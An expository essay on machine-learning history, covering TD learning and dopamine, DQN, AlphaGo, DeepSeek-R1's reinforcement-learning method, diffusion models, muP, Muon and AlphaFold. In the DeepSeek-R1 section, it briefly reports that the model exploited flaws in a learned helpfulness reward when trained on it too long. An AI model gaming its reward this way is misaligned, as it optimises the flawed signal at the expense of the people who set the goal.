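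In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used TD learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, where the only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. Chris Watkins, who worked at Philips and had left Cambridge without finishing his doctorate, read their paper on a flight home from a conference in 1987. The algorithm seemed "curiously unrelated to other theory", Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025*. He found the missing theory in a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in the company library.

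Watkins's 1989 thesis introduced Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, and sketched a proof that these values converge to the correct ones. Peter Dayan, then a student in Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not prove enough, and he and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992. So psychology suggested the algorithm that balanced the pole, and control theory explained it about six years later.

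Barto was also surprised to learn that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a similar rule in the 1950s. The program adjusted the score of each position towards the score of a later one. Barto found no sign in Samuel's and Bellman's publications that they knew of each other's work.

### Dopamine neurons

Barto and Sutton developed their theory without knowing about the behavior of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz was recording the activity of these neurons in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this activity with the TD error. The table makes the same comparison using the values from the bell example.

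| Event | TD error | Response of most recorded neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Food arrives unexpectedly | 1 − 0 = 1 | Fired more |
| The bell sounds unexpectedly | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Fired more |
| Food arrives as expected | 1 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected food fails to arrive | 0 − 1 = −1 | Fired less |

Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons followed this pattern. Neuroscientists did not accept the idea at once. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, an earlier paper by Montague and others was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996.

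Much of the recording came before the comparison, so the match was not strictly a prediction. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested a strict prediction. If dopamine carries the prediction error, triggering it artificially should undo blocking. They activated dopamine neurons in rats when a fully expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

Other results fit less well. Dopamine release can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The standard theory rules this out, although a small change to the value function can account for it. Dopamine also affects learning when there is no reward, which is harder to explain. Dudhabhate and Costa think neuroscientists will probably either revise the TD account heavily or abandon it. The algorithm would remain useful to engineers in either case, since Watkins and Dayan's proof does not depend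 on how brains work.

### TD-Gammon and the Atari agent

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. In the early 1990s, by Barto's estimate, dynamic programming would have needed more than 1,000 years to go through them once. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon instead learned from the positions that came up when it played against itself. It used the TD error to train a neural network that estimated the value of a position, and after more than a million games it played almost as well as the best humans.

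TD-Gammon surprised Barto and went beyond what anybody could prove. Watkins and Dayan's proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so correcting one changes others.

Training can diverge even in a network with a single weight w. Suppose the network values two successive positions at w and 2w, and no reward ever comes, so both are really worth 0. If w is 10 and γ is 0.9, the TD error at the first position is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. Training on the first position raises w, which raises the second estimate twice as fast, so the next error is even larger. Training equally often on the second position would lower w again, but Q-learning doesn't guarantee that this happens. After TD-Gammon, many researchers preferred linear models with better guarantees, much as others chose support vector machines over neural networks.

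In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published an agent that learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels and the score, with the same network design and hyperparameters for every game. On 29 of them it reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score. It combined Q-learning with a convolutional network and two stabilizing devices:

- A replay memory stored the last million steps of play, and the agent trained on random samples of them. Successive frames are almost identical, so training on them in order would teach the network about one situation at a time.
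- A target network, a copy of the main network that changed only every 10,000 updates, supplied the value of the next state. This kept the target still while the main network moved towards it.

On the game Breakout, the agent scored 317 with both replay and a target network, 241 with replay alone, 10 with the target network alone, and 3 with neither. The two devices worked in this experiment, but Mnih's team had no proof that training would converge. In the example with one weight, a target network only delays divergence. The estimate climbs from 10 to 18 and stays there until the copy changes, and then the target jumps to 32.4.

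### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its designers first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from online games. They then improved a copy of this network by having it play against other versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win from each position, and a search program used the move predictions and win estimates to explore possible moves.

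The designers chose the combination by testing it. The network that had improved through self-play beat the one trained only on human moves, but the weaker network worked better inside the search. The designers guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games and won 100 games to 0 against the program that had played Lee, a result that fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

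Both programs learned to estimate who would win from the final results of games, rather than using a TD update to learn from the next prediction. They kept Samuel's practice of self-play and the idea of a value for each position.

### Training language models to reason

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its own reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and each one earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The training rule then compared the answers with one another:

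advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and all follow the format, the advantage is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of the words in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers, within limits that prevent large changes. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, much as Kamin's rats did not learn from a cue that gave no new information.

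This first version, R1-Zero, wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it started using the word "wait" much more often when rethinking an answer.

Guo's team call this "self-evolution", which is an overstatement. The original model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The team themselves write that this training lets the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones. One jump in accuracy also resulted directly from the team's decision to double the maximum answer length.

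R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, the team added example answers and further rounds of training, and R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME. They also used a model trained on preferences between answers to reward general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with more steps R1 tended to exploit flaws in that reward. They left out mathematical proofs because checking them was too difficult, and they consider reinforcement learning without a reliable check an unsolved problem.

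In 2025 and 2026, developers extended this kind of training to longer tasks, such as repairing software, where tests can show whether the model succeeded.

### What remains of the original theory

R1's training still uses the law of effect and Rescorla and Wagner's idea that a learner should respond to the difference between a reward and an expectation. Here the expectation is the group's average reward. The training also uses the policy gradient, a mathematical result that shows how to change a program's choices to raise its average reward. Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992, and Sutton and others later extended it.

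R1's training does not use TD learning. The usual method before R1, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues dropped this second model because it takes about as much memory as the language model being trained. Predicting the reward is also very hard, since a reasoning model may contradict its earlier steps.

DeepSeek compared its method with the older one on a smaller model. The older method has a setting, λ, that determines how much it learns from differences between successive predictions, as TD learning does. At the common default of 0.95, it did considerably worse than DeepSeek's method. At 1.0, where the successive predictions cancel out and leave only the final reward and one starting prediction, it did almost as well. This is one test on mathematics problems, but it suggests that the most distinctive part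 of the 1980s theory did not help there.

### The Turing Award's account

In March 2025 ACM, the main professional society for computing, gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award (ACM, 2025). Its announcement traces a line from psychology, through the mathematics that Bellman worked on, to AlphaGo and ChatGPT. It calls TD learning their "foremost contribution" and adds that their algorithms have since helped to explain dopamine. The US National Science Foundation describes Barto's career as a journey from basic science to AI breakthroughs, though as a public funder of his work it has an obvious interest in that reading.

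The link to psychology is well supported. Klopf's hypothesis came out of Thorndike's law, and the TD rule extends the Rescorla-Wagner formula. The announcement is less accurate in describing Barto and Sutton as drawing on the mathematics from the start. Barto describes the connection to dynamic programming as a surprise, and Watkins found it independently while trying to explain an algorithm that already worked.

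The announcement also ranks TD learning as the foremost contribution but illustrates it with poorly chosen examples, because AlphaGo did not use TD learning to estimate who would win. The Atari agent would have been a better example. AlphaGo and R1 owe more to policy gradients, which ACM also lists among the two men's contributions, and to the general framework of states, actions and rewards.

### Theory and engineering in reinforcement learning

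The idea of reinforcement learning came from theory more clearly than the idea in any earlier case except reverse-mode differentiation. Correct explanations of why the methods worked were slower to arrive. Q-learning with a table had a correct explanation by 1992, nine years after the pole-balancing program. The Atari agent's training was not guaranteed to converge, and nobody can derive from theory why R1-Zero began to check its own answers.

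For decades, reinforcement learning was short of computing power because learning from reward takes so many attempts. Language models also had to get some answers right before they could learn this way. Guo's team name hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power as the essential ingredients, but these are useless if all 16 attempts at a question fail, because every advantage is then zero.

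The theory made its best advance predictions about animals. Rescorla and Wagner's formula predicted that two well-trained cues would weaken when presented together, and the dopamine theory predicted that stimulating certain neurons would undo blocking. For machines, theorists could prove that Q-learning with a table would eventually find the best actions, but they could not predict how well TD-Gammon would play or how far R1-Zero's score would rise.

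## Diffusion models and hyperparameter transfer, where theory came first

Theory led more directly to diffusion models and hyperparameter transfer than to reinforcement learning. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, came from physics. Hyperparameter transfer, a rule for choosing the settings of very large networks, came from calculations about infinitely wide ones.

### Turning data into noise and back

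A program that generates new pictures needs some measure of how probable each picture is. A flexible formula can easily give every picture a score, but turning the scores into probabilities means dividing each one by the total for all possible pictures. Adding up that total directly is impractical, because there are about 10^7,398 possible colour pictures even at 32 pixels square.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues avoided computing the total in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) by using an idea from the physics of systems that are still changing, such as ink spreading through water. They added noise to the data in many small steps until only noise was left, and trained a network to undo each step. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and runs the learned steps.

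Each step towards noise shrinks the data slightly and adds a random number:

new x = √(1 − β) × old x + √β × random number

The random numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β sets the size of the step. Suppose every data point is either −1 or 1, equally often, and β is 0.02. Several steps combine into one:

noisy x = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is 0.98 raised to the number of steps. After 11 steps, a is 0.80, so an original value of 1 with noise of −1 becomes 0.894 − 0.447 = 0.447. After 500 steps, a is 0.00004 and almost nothing of the original remains.

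To go backwards from 0.447, the network has to estimate the noise. The value could have come from 1 with noise of −1, or from −1 with noise of 3. Noise of 3 is rare, so the first origin is about 55 times as likely. The best estimate averages the two, 0.982 × (−1) + 0.018 × 3 = −0.93. Going back one step removes a small part of this noise:

previous x ≈ (0.447 + 0.02 ÷ 0.447 × 0.93) ÷ √0.98 = 0.49

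The program adds a little fresh noise and repeats the calculation, and the value usually drifts to 1.

The small steps matter because of a result that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues take from a 1949 paper by the mathematician William Feller. If the steps are small, the value one step earlier follows almost a single bell curve, so the network only has to predict its mean and spread. By contrast, the original behind 0.447 is either 1 or −1, and for real pictures the possible originals are far too varied to describe. Working back one small step at a time therefore turns learning a distribution into ordinary prediction, as with the postage neuron.

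### Score matching

A separate group of methods avoided the impossible total by using the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability as the data point changes. Dividing every probability by the same total doesn't change this slope. *On foundation of generative statistics with G-entropy* (2024) credits Hyvärinen with score matching, a method published in 2005 for estimating the score from examples. A program can then generate data by repeatedly moving each point in the direction of its score and adding some noise. Physicists call this procedure Langevin dynamics, after Langevin's work from 1908.

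Scores are hard to estimate in regions with little data. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, dealt with this by adding different amounts of noise to the data and learning the scores at each noise level. Their sampler starts at the highest noise level and works down to the lowest.

This is very close to a diffusion model. In the example, the score at 0.447 is the estimated noise with its sign reversed, divided by the noise's size, or 0.93 ÷ 0.447 = 2.1. The score is positive, so slightly larger values are more probable. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this relationship between the noise and the score holds generally, and that training a diffusion model to predict noise closely resembles score matching at many noise levels.

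### What made diffusion models competitive

Ho and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration that diffusion models could produce high-quality pictures. They used the new connection to redesign the training and measured the results on small photographs with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better.

| What the network predicts | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
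| Mean of the previous step | From the theory | 13.22 |
| Mean and spread of the previous step | From the theory | 23.69 |
| Mean of the previous step | Simplified | Training unstable |
| Noise | From the theory | 13.51 |
| Noise | Simplified | 3.17 |

Neither change helped by itself. Predicting noise did about as well as predicting the mean, and simplifying the loss made the version that predicted the mean unstable. Together they produced a score slightly better than the 3.26 of the best comparable rival, a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Song and Ermon's method had scored 25.32. On larger pictures, of bedrooms 256 pixels square, the best diffusion model did worse than a rival adversarial network, scoring 4.90 to its 2.65.

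Predicting noise came from the derivation, but the simplified loss departed from it. The theory gives each noise level its own weight in the loss, and Ho and colleagues dropped the weights because the pictures looked better without them. They suggested that this lets the network concentrate on the harder, noisier cases. The simplified loss was slightly worse by the theory's own measure, which is how well the model compresses pictures.

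Ho and colleagues made other choices by trial and error, testing three noise schedules, four dropout rates and two optimizers. They cut the learning rate to a tenth for larger images because training seemed unstable. They never varied some settings, including the number of steps (1,000) and the batch size. The formula for each denoising step again came from theory, since it follows from β, whereas Song and Ermon had set the corresponding numbers by hand.

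In the example, perfect estimates of the noise always lead back to −1 or 1, the only values in the data. A network that predicted noise perfectly for a finite set of photographs would likewise only reproduce those photographs. Diffusion models make new pictures because networks generalize in some useful way, which the equations for adding noise do not explain. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, materials and weather forecasting among the later uses of diffusion models.

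### Why wider networks need a lower learning rate

Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Developers can't simply reuse a learning rate that works well for a narrow network when they train a wide one, and a small calculation shows why.

In a network with one input, n neurons, one output and no nonlinear step, the output is the sum over all neurons of a first-layer weight times a second-layer weight. In the standard setup, first-layer weights start at a size of about 1 and second-layer weights at about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes each second-layer weight in proportion to the first-layer weight it is multiplied by. All n changes therefore move the output in the same direction, by about n times the error in total.

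The learning rate therefore has to fall in proportion to 1/n, but then the first layer hardly learns. With 10,000 neurons, each first-layer weight is about 1 in size and moves by only about 0.000001 times the error.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) works out what happens to such setups as the width becomes infinite. Each layer's neurons then behave like independent draws from one distribution, and one can calculate how that distribution changes at every training step. The paper proves that any setup that trains stably either learns features or reduces to a kernel method such as the neural tangent kernel, but not both; the standard setup reduces to a kernel method.

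They then derived the Maximal Update Parametrization, or muP, in which every layer learns as much as possible without the output blowing up. In the small network, muP starts the second-layer weights at about 1/n and gives them a learning rate of 1/n, while the first layer gets a learning rate of n. At any width, one step then changes the output by about twice the error and the first-layer weights by about as much as the error.

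### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If the best settings no longer depend on width, developers can find them on a small model and copy them to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They ran a random search on a model with 40 million weights, 168 times smaller, and trained the full model with the best settings they found. The search used 7 percent as much compute as training the full model once.

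The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 72.0 percent, and the model with the original settings scored 66.7 percent. Overall, it was comparable to a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

The comparison was imperfect, however. The team discovered too late that the retrained model handled word positions differently, and they had to train the muP model with more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging. A test with the language model BERT is better evidence. Copying settings from a small model made training diverge in the standard setup, while with muP the copied settings beat the published ones.

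Even if the 6.7-billion-weight model was better, its settings might not have been the best for its size. Lingle, an independent researcher, tested this directly in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024). He first trained standard transformers of three widths at several learning rates. The table gives the validation loss at three of these rates.

| Width | Rate 1/1,024 | Rate 1/256 | Rate 1/64 |
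|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | 3.706 |
| 512 | 3.013 | 2.967 | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | 2.738 | 2.902 | 7.247 |

Each time the width quadrupled, the best learning rate fell to a quarter of its previous value, as the theory predicts. The best rate for the narrowest model ruined the training of the widest. With muP, the same rate was best for models with 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion weights. With a finer search, the best rate drifted slightly.

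Lingle also found cases where the transfer failed. Some normalization layers with adjustable scales broke it, as did the usual division by √d in attention when the smallest model was very narrow. The common form of weight decay, which AdamW uses to shrink weights, also caused problems.

Later papers have questioned the explanation more than the result. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) argues that muP's practical benefit resembles that of a warmup, and that much of the remaining benefit comes from a separate setting for weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that muP transfers settings well even where its assumptions fail. Changing only the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, made the standard setup transfer settings almost as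 well. Yang's team had identified that layer as learning too slowly in wide networks, so their diagnosis holds up better than their argument that only muP allows transfer.

Yang's team also did not know why the best learning rate stops changing at a small width while the loss keeps improving as the network grows. The method would be useless if either were not true.

### Muon

The Muon optimizer combines theory and experiment more evenly. Jordan, Jin and colleagues released it in *Muon* (2024) as a replacement for Adam in a network's hidden layers. A hidden layer's weights form a table that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Adam scales the update to each entry separately, while Muon adjusts the table as a whole.

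Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the running average of the slopes is the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3).

| Table | Rows | Stretches input (1, 1) by | Stretches input (1, −1) by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slopes | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam's first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon's step | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam's step ignores the second kind of input. Muon keeps the directions in the slope table but makes all the stretches equal. Calculating this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do quickly.

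Jeremy Bernstein, one of Muon's inventors, later derived the rule by asking which change to the table lowers the loss fastest, among all changes that stretch no input by more than a factor of 1. Multiplying each entry by the matching slope and adding the products gives a score for each change. Muon's table scores 3 + 3 = 6. Adam's table must be halved to respect the limit, and scores only 4. But *Matrix Optimizers*, a set of personal notes, points out that such derivations start from a choice of how to measure the size of a step, and that no single choice is right.

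Muon's reputation came from speed contests. Using it, Jordan and colleagues cut the record for training a small image network to 94 percent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one graphics card, and reached the performance of a small GPT-2 model 1.35 times faster than the previous record. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2, scaled Muon up by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

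By 2026 developers were increasingly using Muon for language models, and the remaining questions were mostly practical. *Dion* (2025) had estimated that existing versions would add about 24 seconds of computation to each training step for a model with 405 billion weights. *DMuon* (2026) removes duplicated work and reports average step times within 2 percent of AdamW's. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found that every version of Muon it tested beat AdamW on three models with up to 1.39 billion weights. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of the Portuguese-language model Tucano 2 chose Muon after it gave steadier gradients in a trial on 25 billion tokens.

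The theory is still incomplete. Muon is supposed to work because it evens out steep and shallow directions. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) objects that this advantage should then last throughout training, but Muon usually makes fast progress early and slows down later.

### Narrow questions and cheap tests

| | Diffusion models | Hyperparameter transfer | Muon |
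|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the idea come from? | Statistical physics | Calculations about infinite width | Earlier optimizers, with some theory |
| When did a correct explanation exist? | Before 2015 for reversing the noise, not yet for why the pictures are new | Before the 2022 test, though researchers dispute parts of it | A partial one came after the first records |
| Which input was scarce? | Understanding of how to train them | Understanding of how settings scale | Probably a fast approximation |
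| What did theory predict in advance? | That small steps are reversible, but not how good the pictures would be | How the best learning rate changes with width | Little about speed |

A lack of good network designs may have delayed diffusion models. The network that Ho and colleagues used combined several designs that were not available in 2015, including self-attention from the transformer. Compute was probably not the cause of the delay, since they trained their best small-image model in under 11 hours on hardware they describe as similar to eight graphics cards.

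The theory behind both main cases addressed a narrower question than VC theory, whose guarantee holds for any data. Yang and Hu mainly asked how the size of each update changes with width, which they could answer without knowing anything about language. They worked in the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics becomes solvable, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues similarly relied on the limit of very small steps. Since real widths and step sizes are finite, researchers had to check that the results still held in practice. The first checks took little compute. A sweep of learning rates on small networks can show within hours whether the best rate falls as 1/width, so a wrong theory would have failed long before anyone paid to train a model with billions of weights.

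## AlphaFold and fifty years of protein data

Diffusion models and muP began with calculations. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended much more on measurements that biologists had been collecting since the 1970s. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Their half was for accurate predictions, since AlphaFold offers no theory of how proteins fold. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

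### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that working out one shape in the laboratory takes months to years. Researchers had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins but knew the sequences of billions.

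In 1961 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues reported that ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA, could regain its working shape by itself after they had unfolded it. The principle now known as Anfinsen's dogma holds that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, so its sequence determines its shape. In theory, one could calculate the energy of every possible shape and pick the lowest. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, give two reasons why this is difficult. An energy formula that is both accurate and quick to calculate is hard to find, and there are far too many shapes to check. If each of 100 residues could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes.

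Anfinsen's dogma also has exceptions. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and others never settle into one.

### The Protein Data Bank and CASP

In the 1960s, crystallographers had to post boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes to share a structure. At a meeting in June 1971, Walter Hamilton offered to host a shared archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the Protein Data Bank opened that year with seven structures. *The data universe of structural biology* notes that early deposits were voluntary and that people already expected the data to help predict structures. ImageNet's creators likewise built their dataset before any program could make full use of it, but they finished within a few years.

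By 2022 the Protein Data Bank held nearly 200,000 structures. When it held nearly 90,000, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that redoing them all might cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. At the article's figure of about $70,000 per structure, the total for those 90,000 would be about $6.3 billion.

Sequences are far more plentiful. Jumper's team assembled a database of 2.2 billion sequences from public sources and sorted them into 66 million families of related proteins. Many come from microbes in soil and seawater whose proteins nobody has studied individually.

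The field also had a trustworthy test. In 1994 John Moult and others started CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Entrants therefore cannot adjust their programs to fit the answers. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If those percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the GDT is 77.5.

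### Positions that change together

The sequences of a protein's relatives contain clues to its shape. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, so the descendants that survive tend to have the other charge reversed too. Biologists look for pairs of positions that change together in an alignment, a table with one related protein per row and one position in the chain per column.

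| Related protein | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lysine (+) | glutamate (−) | leucine |
| B | lysine (+) | glutamate (−) | valine |
| C | glutamate (−) | lysine (+) | leucine |
| D | glutamate (−) | lysine (+) | valine |

One can measure the link between two positions by adding up, over every pair of amino acids that occurs:

frequency of the pair × ln(frequency of the pair ÷ product of the two separate frequencies)

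Positions 12 and 47 have two pairs, each with a frequency of 0.5, so the total is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.69. Positions 12 and 60 have four pairs, each with a frequency of 0.25, so the total is 0. Positions 12 and 47 are therefore probably in contact, although they are 35 links apart in the chain. A real analysis needs many more sequences, because a few close relatives may share two residues only because they inherited them from the same ancestor.

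Indirect links cause a further problem. If X touches Y and Y touches Z, then X and Z also tend to change together without touching. Around 2010 several groups solved this with methods from statistical physics, where similar equations describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet affect one another. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* describes the best known, direct coupling analysis. It looks for the probability distribution that matches the observed frequencies and assumes as little else as possible, which has the form:

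probability of a sequence ∝ e^(sum of a term for each position + sum of a term for each pair of positions)

The term for a pair measures its direct link. The simplest version calculates these terms by inverting the table of correlations. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between X and Y, 0.8 between Y and Z, and 0.64 between X and Z. Ignoring signs, inverting this table gives 2.2 for the first two pairs and 0 for X and Z, which removes the false contact between X and Z.

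Neuwald and Altschul (2018), in *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings*, checked thirty large groups of related proteins and found that these scores match contacts in the real structures far better than expected by chance. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that about 98 percent of linked pairs are close in space.

Researchers then used deep learning to infer a protein's shape from the links between its residues. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict the distances between residues from the alignment's statistics, then adjusted a structure by gradient descent to fit those distances. It entered CASP in 2018 and ranked first on the hardest targets.

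### The parts of AlphaFold 2

DeepMind replaced the whole design for the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2 takes in a sequence and its alignment and outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen.

| Part | What it does | Knowledge it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Supplies the sequences of related proteins | Residues in contact evolve together |
| Templates | Supply up to four known structures of related proteins | Related proteins have similar shapes |
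| Pair table | Holds a list of numbers for every two residues, which the alignment updates again and again | A shape is a set of relations between residues |
| Triangle updates | Revise the numbers for one pair using the two other pairs that complete a triangle | Distances must be consistent in space |
| Structure module | Moves each residue as a separate rigid piece | Part of each residue's backbone keeps a fixed shape, and turning a protein round doesn't change it |

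The triangle updates are based on elementary geometry. If residue X is 5 ångströms from Y, and Y is 4 from Z, then X cannot be more than 9 from Z. The network learns how to use this constraint, but its designers decided that it should process residues in threes. The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that uses a modified form of the transformer's attention, processes the alignment and the pair table and performs the triangle updates.

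During training, the AlphaFold team hid some letters of the alignment and had the network fill them in. The network therefore had to learn which positions vary together, instead of using the formula from direct coupling analysis.

AlphaFold relies less on physics than on geometry. Its design has no formula for hydrogen bonds, but the structures it predicts contain them in the right places. A final step adjusts the structure with a conventional physical model of the forces between atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this step removes impossible bond angles and collisions but does not make the prediction more accurate.

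The team also trained the network on its own predictions. A first version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the team kept the ones it rated reliable. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the Protein Data Bank. They cropped the proteins and thinned out the alignments to make it harder for the new network to copy the first one's answers. Jumper's team reports that this method improved accuracy considerably. It let them learn from sequences whose structures no laboratory had determined, but only because they had already trained a good first network on laboratory structures.

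### CASP14 and the ablations

On the 87 protein domains of the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. CASP also ranks entrants by how far they score above the average entry, in standard deviations summed over all targets. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold and 92.1 for the runner-up, Baker's group. Jumper's team also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer structures that had no close relative in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, measured over whole chains, which are harder to predict than single domains.

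The team also ran ablations and found that many components contributed to accuracy. Versions with only one of the two kinds of triangle update were still highly accurate, though using both was better. The team then reran the contest with fewer sequences. Removing one large database lowered the mean GDT by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold does much worse with fewer than about 30 related sequences and gains little from more than 100.

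Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, switched off parts of an open copy of AlphaFold 2 and ran it on 154 proteins. They measured the effect on accuracy with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 indicates that two structures share the same fold. Switching off one kind of attention over the alignment did more harm than switching off any other kind. When all other attention was switched off, the median loss was only 0.089. Triangle attention made little difference for most proteins, but removing both kinds of triangle update ruined the predictions. These results suggest that evolutionary information matters most and that the geometry is partly redundant. They are less decisive than AlphaFold's own ablations, since a network may fail without a part simply because it was never trained that way.

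### AlphaFold 3 and the open versions

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less than AlphaFold 2 on the alignment of related sequences, and it produces the final structure with a diffusion model. It also drops some of the geometry built into AlphaFold 2, including the rigid pieces for each residue. Part of the knowledge that looked essential in 2020 could therefore be replaced by a more general design trained on nearly every kind of structure in the Protein Data Bank.

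Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that AlphaFold 3 was correct about 81 percent of the time on a standard test of placing a small molecule in a protein, compared with 38 percent for the previous best method. When given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 percent, and AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program, reached about 60 percent.

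Other groups have rebuilt both systems. OpenFold reproduces AlphaFold 2, and Chai-1 and Boltz-1 come close to AlphaFold 3 in accuracy. These copies show that other groups can make the published methods work, and they have given outside researchers networks to experiment on. ESMFold needs no alignment because it starts from a language model trained on protein sequences. Its developers used it to predict more than 600 million structures.

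### Did the networks learn physics?

The main objection to calling AlphaFold science-led is that its accuracy does not come from a theory of folding. A network could place every atom correctly by recognising protein families, without any general rule about which shapes have low energy.

Roney and Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like such a rule. They gave it a sequence without an alignment, along with a candidate structure with its amino acids blanked out, and used its confidence to judge how well the two matched. They ranked thousands of candidates this way for each of 133 proteins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, AlphaFold averaged 0.925, against 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy formula. Without an alignment or a candidate, AlphaFold's own predictions were poor, with an average TM-score of 0.408. They concluded that AlphaFold needs evolutionary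 data to find roughly the right shape, but can then judge and refine that shape without the data. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a later study, also describes AlphaFold as having learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural function only close to stable shapes.

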